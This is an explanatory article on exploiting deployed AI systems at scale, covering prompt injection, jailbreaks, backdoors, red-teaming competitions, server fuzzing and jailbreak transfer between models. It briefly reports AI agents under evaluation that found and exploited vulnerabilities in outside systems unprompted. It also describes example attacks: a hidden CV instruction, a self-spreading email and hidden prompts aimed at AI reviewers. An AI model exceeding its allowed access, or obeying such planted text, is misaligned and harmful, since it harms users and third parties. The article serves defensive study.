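# How weaknesses in deployed AI systems are exploited at scale

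## What can be weak in a deployed AI system, and how one weakness reaches many users

In AI security, exploitation at scale means using one weakness to affect many AI products or many of the people who use them. It is possible because a small number of developers train foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and reused in many products, and many more companies build on top of them. A deployment is any installation or product in which a model runs for real users. Many deployments are now agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can act as well as answer. Every week, 700 million or more people use leading AI systems, according to the second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

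A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a system do something its operator or user did not authorise. In a deployed AI system, the weakness may be in the model or in one of the parts around it. Its location largely determines who can repair it and how many other systems have the same problem.

### One request through an email assistant

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages and set up a meeting with anyone who wants one. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes how such a system handles the request. Ordinary software called the agent wrapper sends the request to the model, along with a list of the available tools and a description of each. The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so it produces specially structured text that names a tool. The wrapper recognises that text, runs the tool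 and returns the result to the model without notifying the user. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary reply.

The model itself can be weak. It is a very large set of numbers (weights) that training has adjusted, and nobody wrote its behaviour down as rules. Rescorla contrasts this with ordinary software, which people program directly and whose behaviour they can mostly predict. A model's response to a new input is hard to predict even when the input closely resembles the training data, and the same input can produce different outputs. Training can therefore get some of the model's behaviour wrong. Somebody can also plant behaviour in the model deliberately. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that developers scrape training data from public sources, which attackers can also target, and that many companies start from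 a model that a third party trained.

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests and add filters that check its inputs and outputs. These safeguards typically have gaps, because inputs and outputs are free-form language and no rule covers every phrasing. The filters are often AI models themselves, and NIST warns that their failures may be correlated with those of the model they monitor. Two such safeguards can therefore give less protection than two that fail independently.

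The next part that can be weak is the context, which is all the text the model processes to produce a reply. For the email assistant, this includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the tool descriptions and the emails. The weakness is that the emails, which strangers wrote, are mixed in with the rest of the text.

Some assistants also keep notes, called memory, from one session to the next. Anything in memory returns to the context later, so a sentence planted by an email can still reach the assistant after the email is gone. A company's document store carries much the same risk. NIST cites research in which a single poisoned document in the store an assistant searches could help an attacker achieve several different goals.

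An AI system's tools can also be weak. A tool may only look up a calendar, or it may run any command on the user's computer with the user's own permissions, and Rescorla finds it "very difficult to reason about the safety of any given tool". The usual weakness is that the assistant can do more than the task needs. A skill is a third-party add-on, written partly in ordinary language, that gives an agent a new ability. Skills create a further weakness because installing one puts a stranger's text into the agent's context, and often a stranger's code on the user's machine.

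Last, all of this runs on a server, which can have the usual computer security weaknesses. An intruder may reach users' conversations or the model's weights. NIST also identifies a weakness in how applications use the model's output. An application may paste the output into a web page, or run it as a command, without human supervision. An attacker who can influence the output can then influence the page or the command.

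Rescorla counts five kinds of party behind what the user sees as one product: the model provider, the sources of its training data, the customers who use the model, the suppliers of outside data (here, the senders of the emails), and the operators of outside systems that the tools contact. These parties have little reason to trust one another, and any one of them can make the whole system misbehave.

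People sometimes call weaknesses like these "internal vulnerabilities". The phrase has no settled technical definition, and NIST's glossary has no entry for it. Here it means a weakness in any part of the deployed AI system, from the weights to the server. It does not cover weaknesses in other software that people attack with an AI system's help.

### The basic terms

An exploit is an input or procedure that uses a vulnerability. If the email assistant adds any appointment requested in an email, it has a vulnerability. If a prankster sends an email that makes the assistant add a fake dental appointment to a colleague's calendar, that email is the exploit.

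A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce output that its safeguards should prevent. For example, a student might jailbreak a homework chatbot by wording a request in a way that gets it to swear, even though its developer banned swearing.

In a direct prompt injection, the user is also the attacker, but the target is the developer's instructions. For example, a shoe shop's system prompt might restrict its chatbot to discussing shoes. A customer could type an instruction that overrides the shop's and get a limerick about the sea. This attack doesn't involve safeguards against harmful output, because a limerick isn't harmful.

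Specialists disagree about how "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" relate. Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, complained that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition defines both terms under a broader heading, "direct prompting attack", which partly addresses his complaint. The older usage persists, so a figure for "prompt injection" may include jailbreaks in one source but not in another.

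In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that a model reads while working for someone else. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's software hides a line in their CV that tells the system to approve it for interview, and the system does. NIST observes that the person harmed is often the system's own user, whereas in a jailbreak the user works against the provider.

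A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In NIST's image-recognition example, an attacker tampers with the training so that a small square of white pixels, placed wherever the attacker likes, makes the model give a label the attacker chose. The model can work normally on pictures without the square, so ordinary testing may miss the backdoor.

### Why instructions and data run together

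Databases can enforce a firm boundary between commands and data. Many websites store their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, a visitor types a fragment of SQL into a field meant for, say, a surname, and a carelessly written program includes it in a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the surname separate from the command. The database engine then cannot run the surname as a command, whatever it contains, so programmers don't need to list dangerous inputs.

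A language model has no place for such a fix. It takes a single stream of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. Developers insert markers to show where the system prompt stops and the email starts, and they train models to give the instructions priority. But the markers are part of the same input, and the priority is a learned tendency that usually holds. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model's internal representation of who is speaking depends more on how the text sounds than on how the developer labelled it.

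NIST likens the flaw to the one behind SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks the comparison is dangerous. Both agree that the flaw arises when a system handles data as instructions, but David C objects that the analogy will lead engineers to expect a fix for the underlying cause, and language models don't have one at present. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged component that someone without its privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but on this view they can only make a language model's confusion rarer and limit its consequences. The possible damage then depends on the model's tools, since at worst an attacker could do whatever direct access to them would allow.

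David C says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection the way programmers mitigated SQL injection. The argument is based on how current models work and does not prove that mitigation is impossible, so a different architecture could make it invalid. Rescorla also thinks a robust defence may be infeasible with current architectures, but cites the NCSC, so this is not independent support. It is more certain that nobody yet knows of a robust defence, despite a large literature of proposed defences and attacks that broke them.

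An instruction-following failure in a model has no faulty line of code to rewrite, unlike most ordinary software bugs. With a bug, developers can usually find the faulty lines, correct them and check that the old exploit no longer works. Further training may make the model's failure less frequent, but a clean test result afterwards is evidence only about the inputs tested, and a new phrasing could still trigger the failure.

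By David C's account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites and few of those sites had dealt with the risk. It took a decade of break-ins and leaks before safer defaults made the problem rare. David C fears a repeat as companies build generative AI into most applications. The problem may be harder to solve this time, because web developers had a complete fix they could make the default and AI developers don't.

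### Five routes from one weakness to many users

An attacker who has to start afresh for every victim will not get far. Each route below removes some of that repeated work.

| Route | What the affected systems have in common | How one weakness reaches many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model behind many products | The foundation model | A flaw in the model can appear in every product built on it |
| One attack that works on several models | Similar behaviour, perhaps from similar training | An exploit made for one model also succeeds against others |
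| One planted text read by many agents | A web page, document or message | Each agent that reads the text meets the same instructions |
| One shared component | A skill, dataset, software library or server program | A flaw in the component comes with every installation |
| Compromise that passes from agent to agent | A channel between agents, such as email | Each compromised agent passes the attack on to others |

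NIST says that a foundation model's vulnerabilities can affect a wide range of applications and end users. It adds that each application also creates its own risks, such as exposing its data. A homework helper and an email assistant built on the same model may have the same flaw, but only the assistant can send mail. Sharing a model also has an advantage, because a provider that hosts the model can change it for every customer at once. This isn't possible with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because, as Rescorla notes, nobody can unrelease it.

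The second route depends on transfer, where an attack made for one model also works on another. NIST distinguishes transfer from universality, where an attack works across many different requests to a model. An attack can have either property without the other, but attacks with both are the most useful to an attacker. Attacks can transfer between models that have no components in common, although systems that share components (a monoculture) tend to fail on the same inputs.

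In the third route, the attacker needs no account with any AI company but does need what NIST calls "resource control", the power to change something that a model will later read. The reach of the attacker's text depends on how many agents read it and act on it, and researchers can measure how often such text appears in real content. The fourth route is the software supply chain, an old problem that now extends to new components such as training data and third-party models.

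NIST illustrates the fifth route with an email that causes an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list. In the other four routes, the number of systems that share the weak element limits the damage from the start. With the email, the attacker sends one message, and each assistant it affects sends more. The routes can also combine, since such an email would spread further if most of the assistants it reached ran on the same model.

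### Existing, demonstrated and exploited flaws

A flaw in an AI system may be one that nobody has shown how to exploit, one that researchers have exploited in a test, or one that somebody has used against real victims. Reports about AI security often mix these cases together, and the size of the problem looks quite different depending on which is meant.

CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* has a similar scale for ordinary software, which classes a vulnerability as "Unreported", "Proof-of-Concept" or "Attacked". The scale records what people know. "Unreported" means that no one has published exploit code or reported an attempt, but an attacker could still be quietly using the flaw. The European Parliament's *Cyber Resilience Act* also treats exploited vulnerabilities differently from others. A manufacturer must submit a notification within 72 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability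 in its product, while reporting other vulnerabilities is voluntary.

Indirect prompt injection shows how much the three can differ. The flaw exists wherever a language model processes text from outsiders. Rescorla reports that researchers have demonstrated attacks on Google Workspace and on two browsers with built-in agents, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas. People have also tried the method outside the laboratory. Rescorla cites a 2025 search by a researcher named Lin, who found hidden prompts in 18 papers on a public preprint site, placed there to win praise from AI reviewers. It is unclear whether the prompts changed any reviews, though separate experiments suggest that the method could work in principle.

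An exploit that works once on ordinary software will generally work again on the same version. But an AI model may resist an input several times before the attack succeeds, so researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in a given test that achieve the attacker's aim. A rate of 60%, for example, describes the attacks, tasks and models in that test. It doesn't measure how many people have tried the attack outside it.

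## How weaknesses are found

People search AI systems for weaknesses in four main ways: expert testing, public competitions and bug bounties, automated search against a model, and fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for faults. Each method covers only some parts of a system. For example, people typing messages to a chatbot won't find a memory bug in its server.

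### Expert testing

An expert tester studies how the parts of a system fit together and looks for a place where one part accepts input from another without checking it enough. How much a tester finds depends on what they can access. A company's own testers can read the source code and the system prompt, and may have the model's weights. Outsiders can usually only use the product, or examine a copy of it if it runs on their own machine.

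Pwn2Own, a contest that pays security researchers for working exploits against current software, gives some idea of what outsiders can do. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), the organiser's account of the May event, reports that contestants tried to exploit ten of the 13 AI targets on offer. These included three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Cursor), programs for running models on one's own computer, and a database that supplies documents to models. Each coding agent was exploited by at least one team. The bugs were similar, and two of the Claude Code entries duplicated flaws that other contestants had already shown. Trend Micro blames developer tools that can do more than an agent needs, and agents that ask users to approve risks the users can't judge.

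Each contest team has to deliver a working exploit and a paper explaining it, which gives the developer a good start on a repair. The weakness of expert testing is its coverage, because experts choose what to look at. Three of the AI targets drew no attempts. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, changes so often that a new version can make weeks of work useless. That makes it an unattractive contest target, though many copies are open to the internet. Teams that attacked Nvidia's Megatron Bridge, which converts models between formats, said they had found many exploits but needed only one to win. The number of winning entries is therefore a poor guide to the number of flaws.

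### Public competitions and bug bounties

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. A public competition opens this work to many people instead of a few specialists, and participants need only a web browser. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou and colleagues (2025) describe what they call the largest public red-teaming competition up to that time. Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 different models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

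The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools and a set of rules for the agent to follow. In one, the participant tried to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. AI judges scored the attempts, and human experts handled appeals. Participants eventually got every model to misbehave in every way the organisers had listed.

Zou and colleagues report an overall success rate of 12.7% per user session. A session can contain several attempts, and the success rate per attempt is about 3.4%. Indirect prompt injection had a success rate of 27.1% per session, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

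*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up with a harder test. In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of the action. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

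Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A real attacker would seldom have either advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks, since they didn't test attackers who adapt over several turns.

Competitions compare models well under the same rules and leave a large stock of working attacks for later tests. They miss weaknesses in the real wrapper, tools and server, because the organisers simulate those parts. The results also depend heavily on who takes part. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results. Developers have since replaced the models in both competitions, so the rates don't describe current products.

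A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in a live product. Researchers have the same access as ordinary customers, but they can test the complete live system. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says that the company set up a separate bounty programme for AI in 2025. An invitation-only AI event in Tokyo that April produced more than 70 reports and paid over $400,000 in rewards. Bounties don't show how often attacks succeed, because nobody counts the failed attempts. Researchers also have little reason to pursue a flaw that the programme won't pay for.

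### Automated search against a model

Programs can automate the search for weaknesses. Some send many variations of a request, some use a second model to rewrite each failed attempt, and some keep the most promising variants and recombine them. These methods require only the ability to send inputs and see replies. Gradient-based search also requires the model's weights, because it calculates how a small change to the input would alter the probability of a chosen output. Anyone can run it on an open-weight model. Gray Swan AI built an attacker called Shade by training a model to find weaknesses, and developers have used it to evaluate frontier models before release.

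Automated search can find many weaknesses, and a developer can repeat the same search after every change to the model. But it needs an automatic judge of success, and the search can only be as good as that judge. If the judge checks only for a particular tool call, it will miss harm that the agent does some other way. A fixed collection of attacks also goes out of date. Dziemian and colleagues point to defences whose reported attack success rate was 0% until researchers adapted their attacks to them.

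No single tool covers the whole system. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) compares the open-source options. General security scanners check network services and source code but don't test an agent's behaviour. Auditing tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, check only that connection. Red-teaming frameworks for language models test behaviour but don't identify the server software underneath. The paper presents a competing tool, so its comparison isn't neutral, but the gaps it lists follow from what each kind of tool is designed to do.

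### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Automation matters because an attack that rarely works is likely to succeed at least once if it is tried enough times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a success rate of 0.1%, this probability is about 63% after 1,000 attempts and reaches 95% after about 3,000.

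The table applies the formula to that rate and to the lowest and highest rates in Dziemian and colleagues' competition.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance and that no attempt affects another. Neither is true in practice.

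Some tasks are much harder than others, which an average success rate doesn't show. Suppose the average is 0.1%, but half the tasks have a rate of 0.2% and the other half are impossible. After 1,000 attempts on each task, the attacker will succeed on about 43% of them, compared with the formula's 63%, and can never exceed 50%. This kind of variation always makes the formula overestimate the attacker's success. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines the effect on 159 harmful requests that models should refuse. For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, as in the formula. The average over all the requests improves much more slowly, following a power law, because a few requests have extremely low success rates.

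The same thing seems to have happened with Claude Opus 4.5. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against it in 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario if spread evenly. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they should have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13. Uneven effort probably explains part of the gap, and very hard scenarios probably explain much of the rest.

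Attempts also resemble one another. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of near-identical attacks, the largest of which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. In four of the families, one person had written every attack. If an idea doesn't work on a given model, trying a thousand versions of it is little more likely to succeed than trying one, while a good idea can succeed many times. Attackers also learn as they go. Successes against several models rose more steeply somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found something effective and reused it. In a real deployment, the provider might notice the failures and close the account, which would reduce the attacker's chances.

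A low success rate can be enough when attempts are cheap. If an attempt costs one cent and succeeds 0.1% of the time, a success costs $10 on average. The attacker may then be able to reuse the attack that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally broken, at least half worked again. An agent may also read thousands of outside inputs a day, so an attacker who can get text in front of many agents doesn't need it to work on most of them.

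Testing an attack in one's own chatbot account takes very little effort. Emailing one to a stranger's assistant is riskier because it may alert the stranger, and the attacker may never learn whether it worked.

### Fuzzing the software that serves models

Faults in the server can affect people who sent it nothing unusual. The server runs an inference engine, a program that runs a model for many users at once. To save time, the engine processes requests in batches and stores intermediate results in the KV cache. If two requests begin with the same text, it can reuse the stored results. Requests from different users therefore share memory and processing time, and the engine has to keep them from interfering with each other.

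In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built GRIEF, a fuzzer that looks for vulnerabilities in the systems that serve language models. GRIEF alters a timed schedule of requests, whereas most fuzzers alter one input at a time. The schedule specifies what each client sends, when it sends it and whether it cancels. GRIEF shifts the timings, adds and removes events, and splices schedules together. It measures delays, memory use and cache activity, and keeps the schedules that strain the engine or produce unexpected behavior.

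A model's output can vary even when nothing is wrong, so a strange answer doesn't prove a fault. GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious schedule under controlled conditions and finds the first token at which the two outputs differ. If the original token was almost as likely as the new one, GRIEF classifies the case as harmless variation. Something in the engine probably changed the result if the original token was much less likely.

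Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours on each of two open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities. The engines' developers confirmed ten, and two have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Their breakdown by type adds up to only 13: seven failures to keep requests separate, four severe slowdowns and two crashes. The developers confirmed all seven separation failures.

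To test how such a failure affects users, Zhao and colleagues gave a model maths word problems with known answers. They ran each problem alone, then alongside an ordinary request, then alongside a request that triggered one of the cache faults, ten times each. The answers were stable in the first two conditions. In the third, some were wrong, but they were fluent and well formatted and the server reported no error, so a user would have had no reason to suspect them.

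The fault would let an attacker corrupt a stranger's answer, but apparently not control what the wrong answer says. Zhao and colleagues describe one symptom as a value copied from another request, but when they replayed the fault with three unrelated triggering texts, the corrupted answer was identical each time. They conclude that the fault resembles neither prompt injection nor a leak of someone else's text.

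One slowdown was more severe. Eight clients were using a vLLM server normally, and half of their requests received a first token within about 12 milliseconds. Then a single attacking client began sending valid requests, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, typically after about 19 seconds, and eventually none did. The server stayed up throughout, and service returned to normal when the attacker stopped.

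GRIEF also found a crash in SGLang within about two minutes. Each request in the schedule was valid, and the engine accepted each kind on its own, but together they shut the server down. The crash came some time after the requests that caused it, so the logs just before it looked mostly normal.

This sort of fuzzing requires a copy of the engine that the tester can run and restart. Outsiders can't run or restart a large provider's private engine, but once someone has found a fault, an attacker needs only ordinary customer access to use it. GRIEF finds only faults with symptoms it can recognise, and its rule about near-ties will discard some real faults. The fuzzing runs used a very small model, so they don't show how often these faults occur in commercial services. They also provide no information about jailbreaks or prompt injection.

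### AI systems that look for flaws in AI software

Researchers have also begun to use AI to find weaknesses. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) and *Rise From The Ashes* (2026) use language models to find bugs in the libraries that AI systems run on. At Pwn2Own, every team whose disclosure Trend Micro's writer attended had used a language model at some stage. Many had used a coding agent for the initial search, presumably sometimes to search another coding agent for flaws. All of them reported many false positives, and the benefit was speed. This is some of the most direct evidence on AI-assisted discovery in AI products, but nobody counted how many of the winning flaws a model had found.

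AI agents have also found weaknesses without being directed to. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that surveys AI systems' ability to find and fix software flaws, describes how OpenAI agents under evaluation in July 2026 found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities in outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face and METR, an independent evaluator, both confirmed the episode.

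The best cost figures come from ordinary software. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) describes a study in which the security company Forescout used Claude models to examine networking code. The models cost between $1,200 and $2,300, and the team confirmed 99 vulnerabilities, or roughly $12 to $23 each, excluding labour. The automated analysis took about ten hours and validation took about 80, in addition to the time spent building the system.

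Working exploits cost more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) puts OpenAI's cost at $1,279 for each exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine. OpenAI's agents listed 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours, and the company said the hard part was deciding which were real and urgent. Code that serves models may be easier or harder to search than either target, so these prices are only a rough guide.

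Making flaws easier to find helps both attackers and defenders, but it leaves defenders with more work. Maintainers have to read every report, whereas an attacker needs only one flaw and can ignore the rest. The quality of reports also varies enormously. In figures given by Lbath and colleagues, the share of reports confirmed ranges from about 5% for the curl project in 2025 to 97% for wolfSSL. The Internet Bug Bounty stopped accepting new reports because of the volume of AI-assisted research, according to SecurityWeek. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) argues that open-source projects will be affected most, because the number of reports can grow at machine speed while the people and money to deal with them can't.

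Defenders have some advantages. They can search for flaws before release, and they have the source code, which made Forescout's inspection about six times cheaper than working from compiled programs. But attackers can also read open-source code, and they soon get good tools. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models took about ten months to match the first AI systems that could find flaws unaided and whose reports were mostly correct.

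A defender's own AI search can also miss many vulnerabilities. Forescout's system rediscovered only 33 of 82 known ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports that the security company Echo had three models examine the same three open-source packages. Together they flagged 121 potential issues, 100 of which came from a single model. Echo ran each model once and didn't confirm every issue, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance or error. But if the pattern holds for real flaws, a company that checks its AI product with one model could easily miss a flaw that an attacker finds with another.

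## When one attack works on many models

A flaw in one foundation model can expose every product built on it to the same attack. Models from different developers may share weaknesses too, because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, separately built systems seem to process information in similar ways. These shared weaknesses are harder to explain, and much harder to measure, than those inherited from a common model.

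### The monoculture argument

The worry is older than today's language models. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance of desktop computing endangered computing at large because a single exploit can bring down a whole network of machines running identical software. They thought a monoculture in operating systems was as unwise as one in farming (quoted by EDRi, a European digital rights group). Ward (2003), in *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk*, explained "monoculture" to readers as a new term. The security firm @stake fired Geer, its chief technical officer, and said it had not approved the report's release.

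*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) makes a related argument about decisions. Suppose one algorithm ranks job applicants more accurately than any employer could alone. Each employer gains by adopting it, but once they all use it, they all make the same mistakes. Together they can end up worse off than if each had kept its own, less accurate method.

An attacker looks for an input on which a shared system fails, then deliberately reuses it. Two 2026 papers on algorithmic monoculture settle little about such attacks on AI because they deal with ordinary mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, which covers automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, warns against condemning monoculture on the strength of a quick analogy with agriculture and finds that some considerations favour it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*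 models a hiring market in which monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare.

Geer and colleagues were writing about identical software, but the same attack can work on language models that aren't identical. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that some attacks transferred between models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. Researchers had known of the same effect in image classifiers for about a decade. Transfer helps attackers because they can develop an attack against an open-weight model on their own computer, where no provider sees the failed attempts, and then try it on a commercial service.

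An attack that works on one model often fails on others. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes transfer as highly inconsistent, especially against models with heavy safety training. It cites *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* and *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, whose titles summarize their results. But the largest family of near-identical attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition worked on nine of the 13 models, several of them commercial. The useful question is what determines whether an attack transfers.

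### Why separately built models might share a weakness

Researchers have proposed four main causes, and any two models may share some or all of them.

Different models overlap most commonly in their training data. Developers collect much of the same public text and code, so their models learn similar habits and may learn from the same poisoned material. Architecture is the next most common overlap, since most language models are variations on one basic design. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant and teaches it what to refuse, can also overlap. If two companies use similar examples and tests, their models may have gaps in the same places.

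Distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), is an inexpensive way to pass on ability. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to give smaller Qwen and Llama models some of the reasoning ability of its R1 model, and outside developers have trained open models on text attributed to Anthropic's Claude. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that models can also transmit behavioural traits through data that shows no visible sign of them. A student might therefore inherit a teacher's weakness from harmless examples.

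Angell and colleagues tested whether similar models have similar weaknesses. They gave 20 open-weight models from three families the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded how each model represented each prompt internally. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly. They considered two models similar if their lists overlapped a lot. They then ran 10,329 known jailbreak inputs on all 20 models, sampled ten responses to each, and checked how well an input's strength against one model predicted its success against another.

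No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similarity can't fully explain it. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among the larger models (at least 14 billion weights).

This is only a correlation, and similar models often come from the same family and share much else. Angell and colleagues therefore took three pairs of models, each pair drawn from different families, and distilled one model into the other using only its answers to harmless requests. Jailbreaks then transferred between the two more often, which is fairly good evidence that distillation can pass on weaknesses as well as abilities. However, the experiment covered just three pairs, newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the increase in transfer did not closely match the increase in measured similarity. Angell and colleagues suggest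 this mismatch arose because they measured similarity at a single layer of each model, while a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model.

### Counting the attacks needed to break a group

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for an attacker who has a handful of different attacks. Neither attack success rates nor transfer rates cover this case, because the first describe one model at a time and the second describe how widely a single attack works across models.

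Systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) measures how many distinct attacks are needed to break a stated share of a group of models. It equals k/M, where k is the smallest number of attacks that will do this and M is the number of models in the group. A low score means a few attacks are enough.

For example, an attacker might target five models, A to E, where one input breaks A, B and C, and another breaks D and E. No single input breaks all five, so the attacker needs at least two inputs and SAR is 2/5, or 0.4. If no input broke more than one model, the attacker would need five and SAR would be 1. If only three of the five models had to fail, the first input would be enough and SAR would be 0.2.

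The familiar measures may not show these differences. In both versions of the example where all five models must fail, an attacker can break every model, so the attack success rate is 100%. Now suppose one input breaks A, B and C as before, but D and E each need a separate attack. The best single attack still breaks 60% of the models, as in the first version, but SAR rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

However, a score of 1 can describe models with completely separate weaknesses or models that resisted the attacks, because Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also assign it when no set of attacks breaks enough of the group.

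Finding the true minimum would mean checking an impossibly large number of inputs and combinations. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a greedy procedure instead, which takes the best option it can find at each step:

1. Put every model on a list of unbroken models.
2. Search for one input that breaks as many models on the list as possible.
3. Keep that input, and cross off the models it broke.
4. Search again, aiming only at the models still on the list.
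5. If a search breaks nothing, attack one remaining model alone, and drop that model if this fails too.
6. Stop once the chosen share of the group has fallen, and divide the number of inputs kept by the size of the group. If the list runs out first, the score is 1.

The result is an upper bound because every input kept is a working attack. The true minimum may be lower, since the search may have missed an input that breaks more models. Picking the input that breaks the most remaining models at each step can also lead to more attacks than necessary. Suppose one input breaks models A, B and C, another breaks D, E and F, and a third breaks B, C, D and E. The procedure picks the third input first because it breaks the most models, then needs the other two to break A and F, even though those two alone would have broken all six.

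Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove a limit on this waste. When all eight models in a group must fail, the estimate is at most about 3.1 times the true minimum if every search finds the best available input. If the searches find inputs that break only half as many models as the best input would, the limit rises to about 5.2 times. The researchers treat the result as a guide rather than a guarantee because nobody can observe how good the searches are.

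### What happened after distillation

The first experiments used small models that recognise handwritten digits, because the researchers could control how these models differed. They built three groups of 20 models. Models in the first group differed only in their random starting values. The second group also varied the training data and methods, and the third varied the architecture as well. When attacks could alter an image only slightly, the third group had substantially higher SAR than the others. It kept an advantage when the researchers allowed larger alterations.

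They then trained 20 of the varied digit models on labels from one shared teacher. Breaking 85% of them then took substantially fewer attacks, although each model stayed about as hard to break on its own. This is the cleanest evidence in the paper that a common teacher can make weaknesses overlap without making the individual models weaker, but digit recognisers are very different from chatbots, so the result may not apply to them.

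The main results for language models come from a group of eight models from five developers and a group of six (five Qwen models and one Llama). Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared the original models with versions trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and then with versions trained further on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. (Some passages of the paper give the version as 4.5.) The table shows how many attacks their procedure needed, averaged over 100 harmful requests. The figures for breaking half a group follow from the SAR values they report.

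| Group and target | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1 and Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight models, break all | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Eight models, break half | 2.040 | 1.488 | 1.400 |
| Six models, break all | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Six models, break half | 1.218 | 1.212 | 1.008 |

Every figure falls, but in the group of eight most of the total fall came after the first round of distillation, while in the group of six most of it came after the second. So the results don't give a typical size for the effect, or show that one teacher is worse than the other. The results for the original models are perhaps as striking as those for the distilled ones, since even before any of this training, about two attacks were enough on average to break half of a group drawn from five developers.

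The authors' explanation for the fall is that models that share a teacher may come to share weaknesses. But further training can also damage a model's refusals, as Angell and colleagues point out, and weaker models need fewer attacks even if they share no weaknesses. A model that complies with a harmful request before anyone attacks it counts as already broken, which could add to this effect. In a separate test on ten small language models, SAR for breaking 85% of the group fell by 15.0%, while the models' individual robustness fell by 5.3%. So individual weakening may account for some of the fall but probably not all of it.

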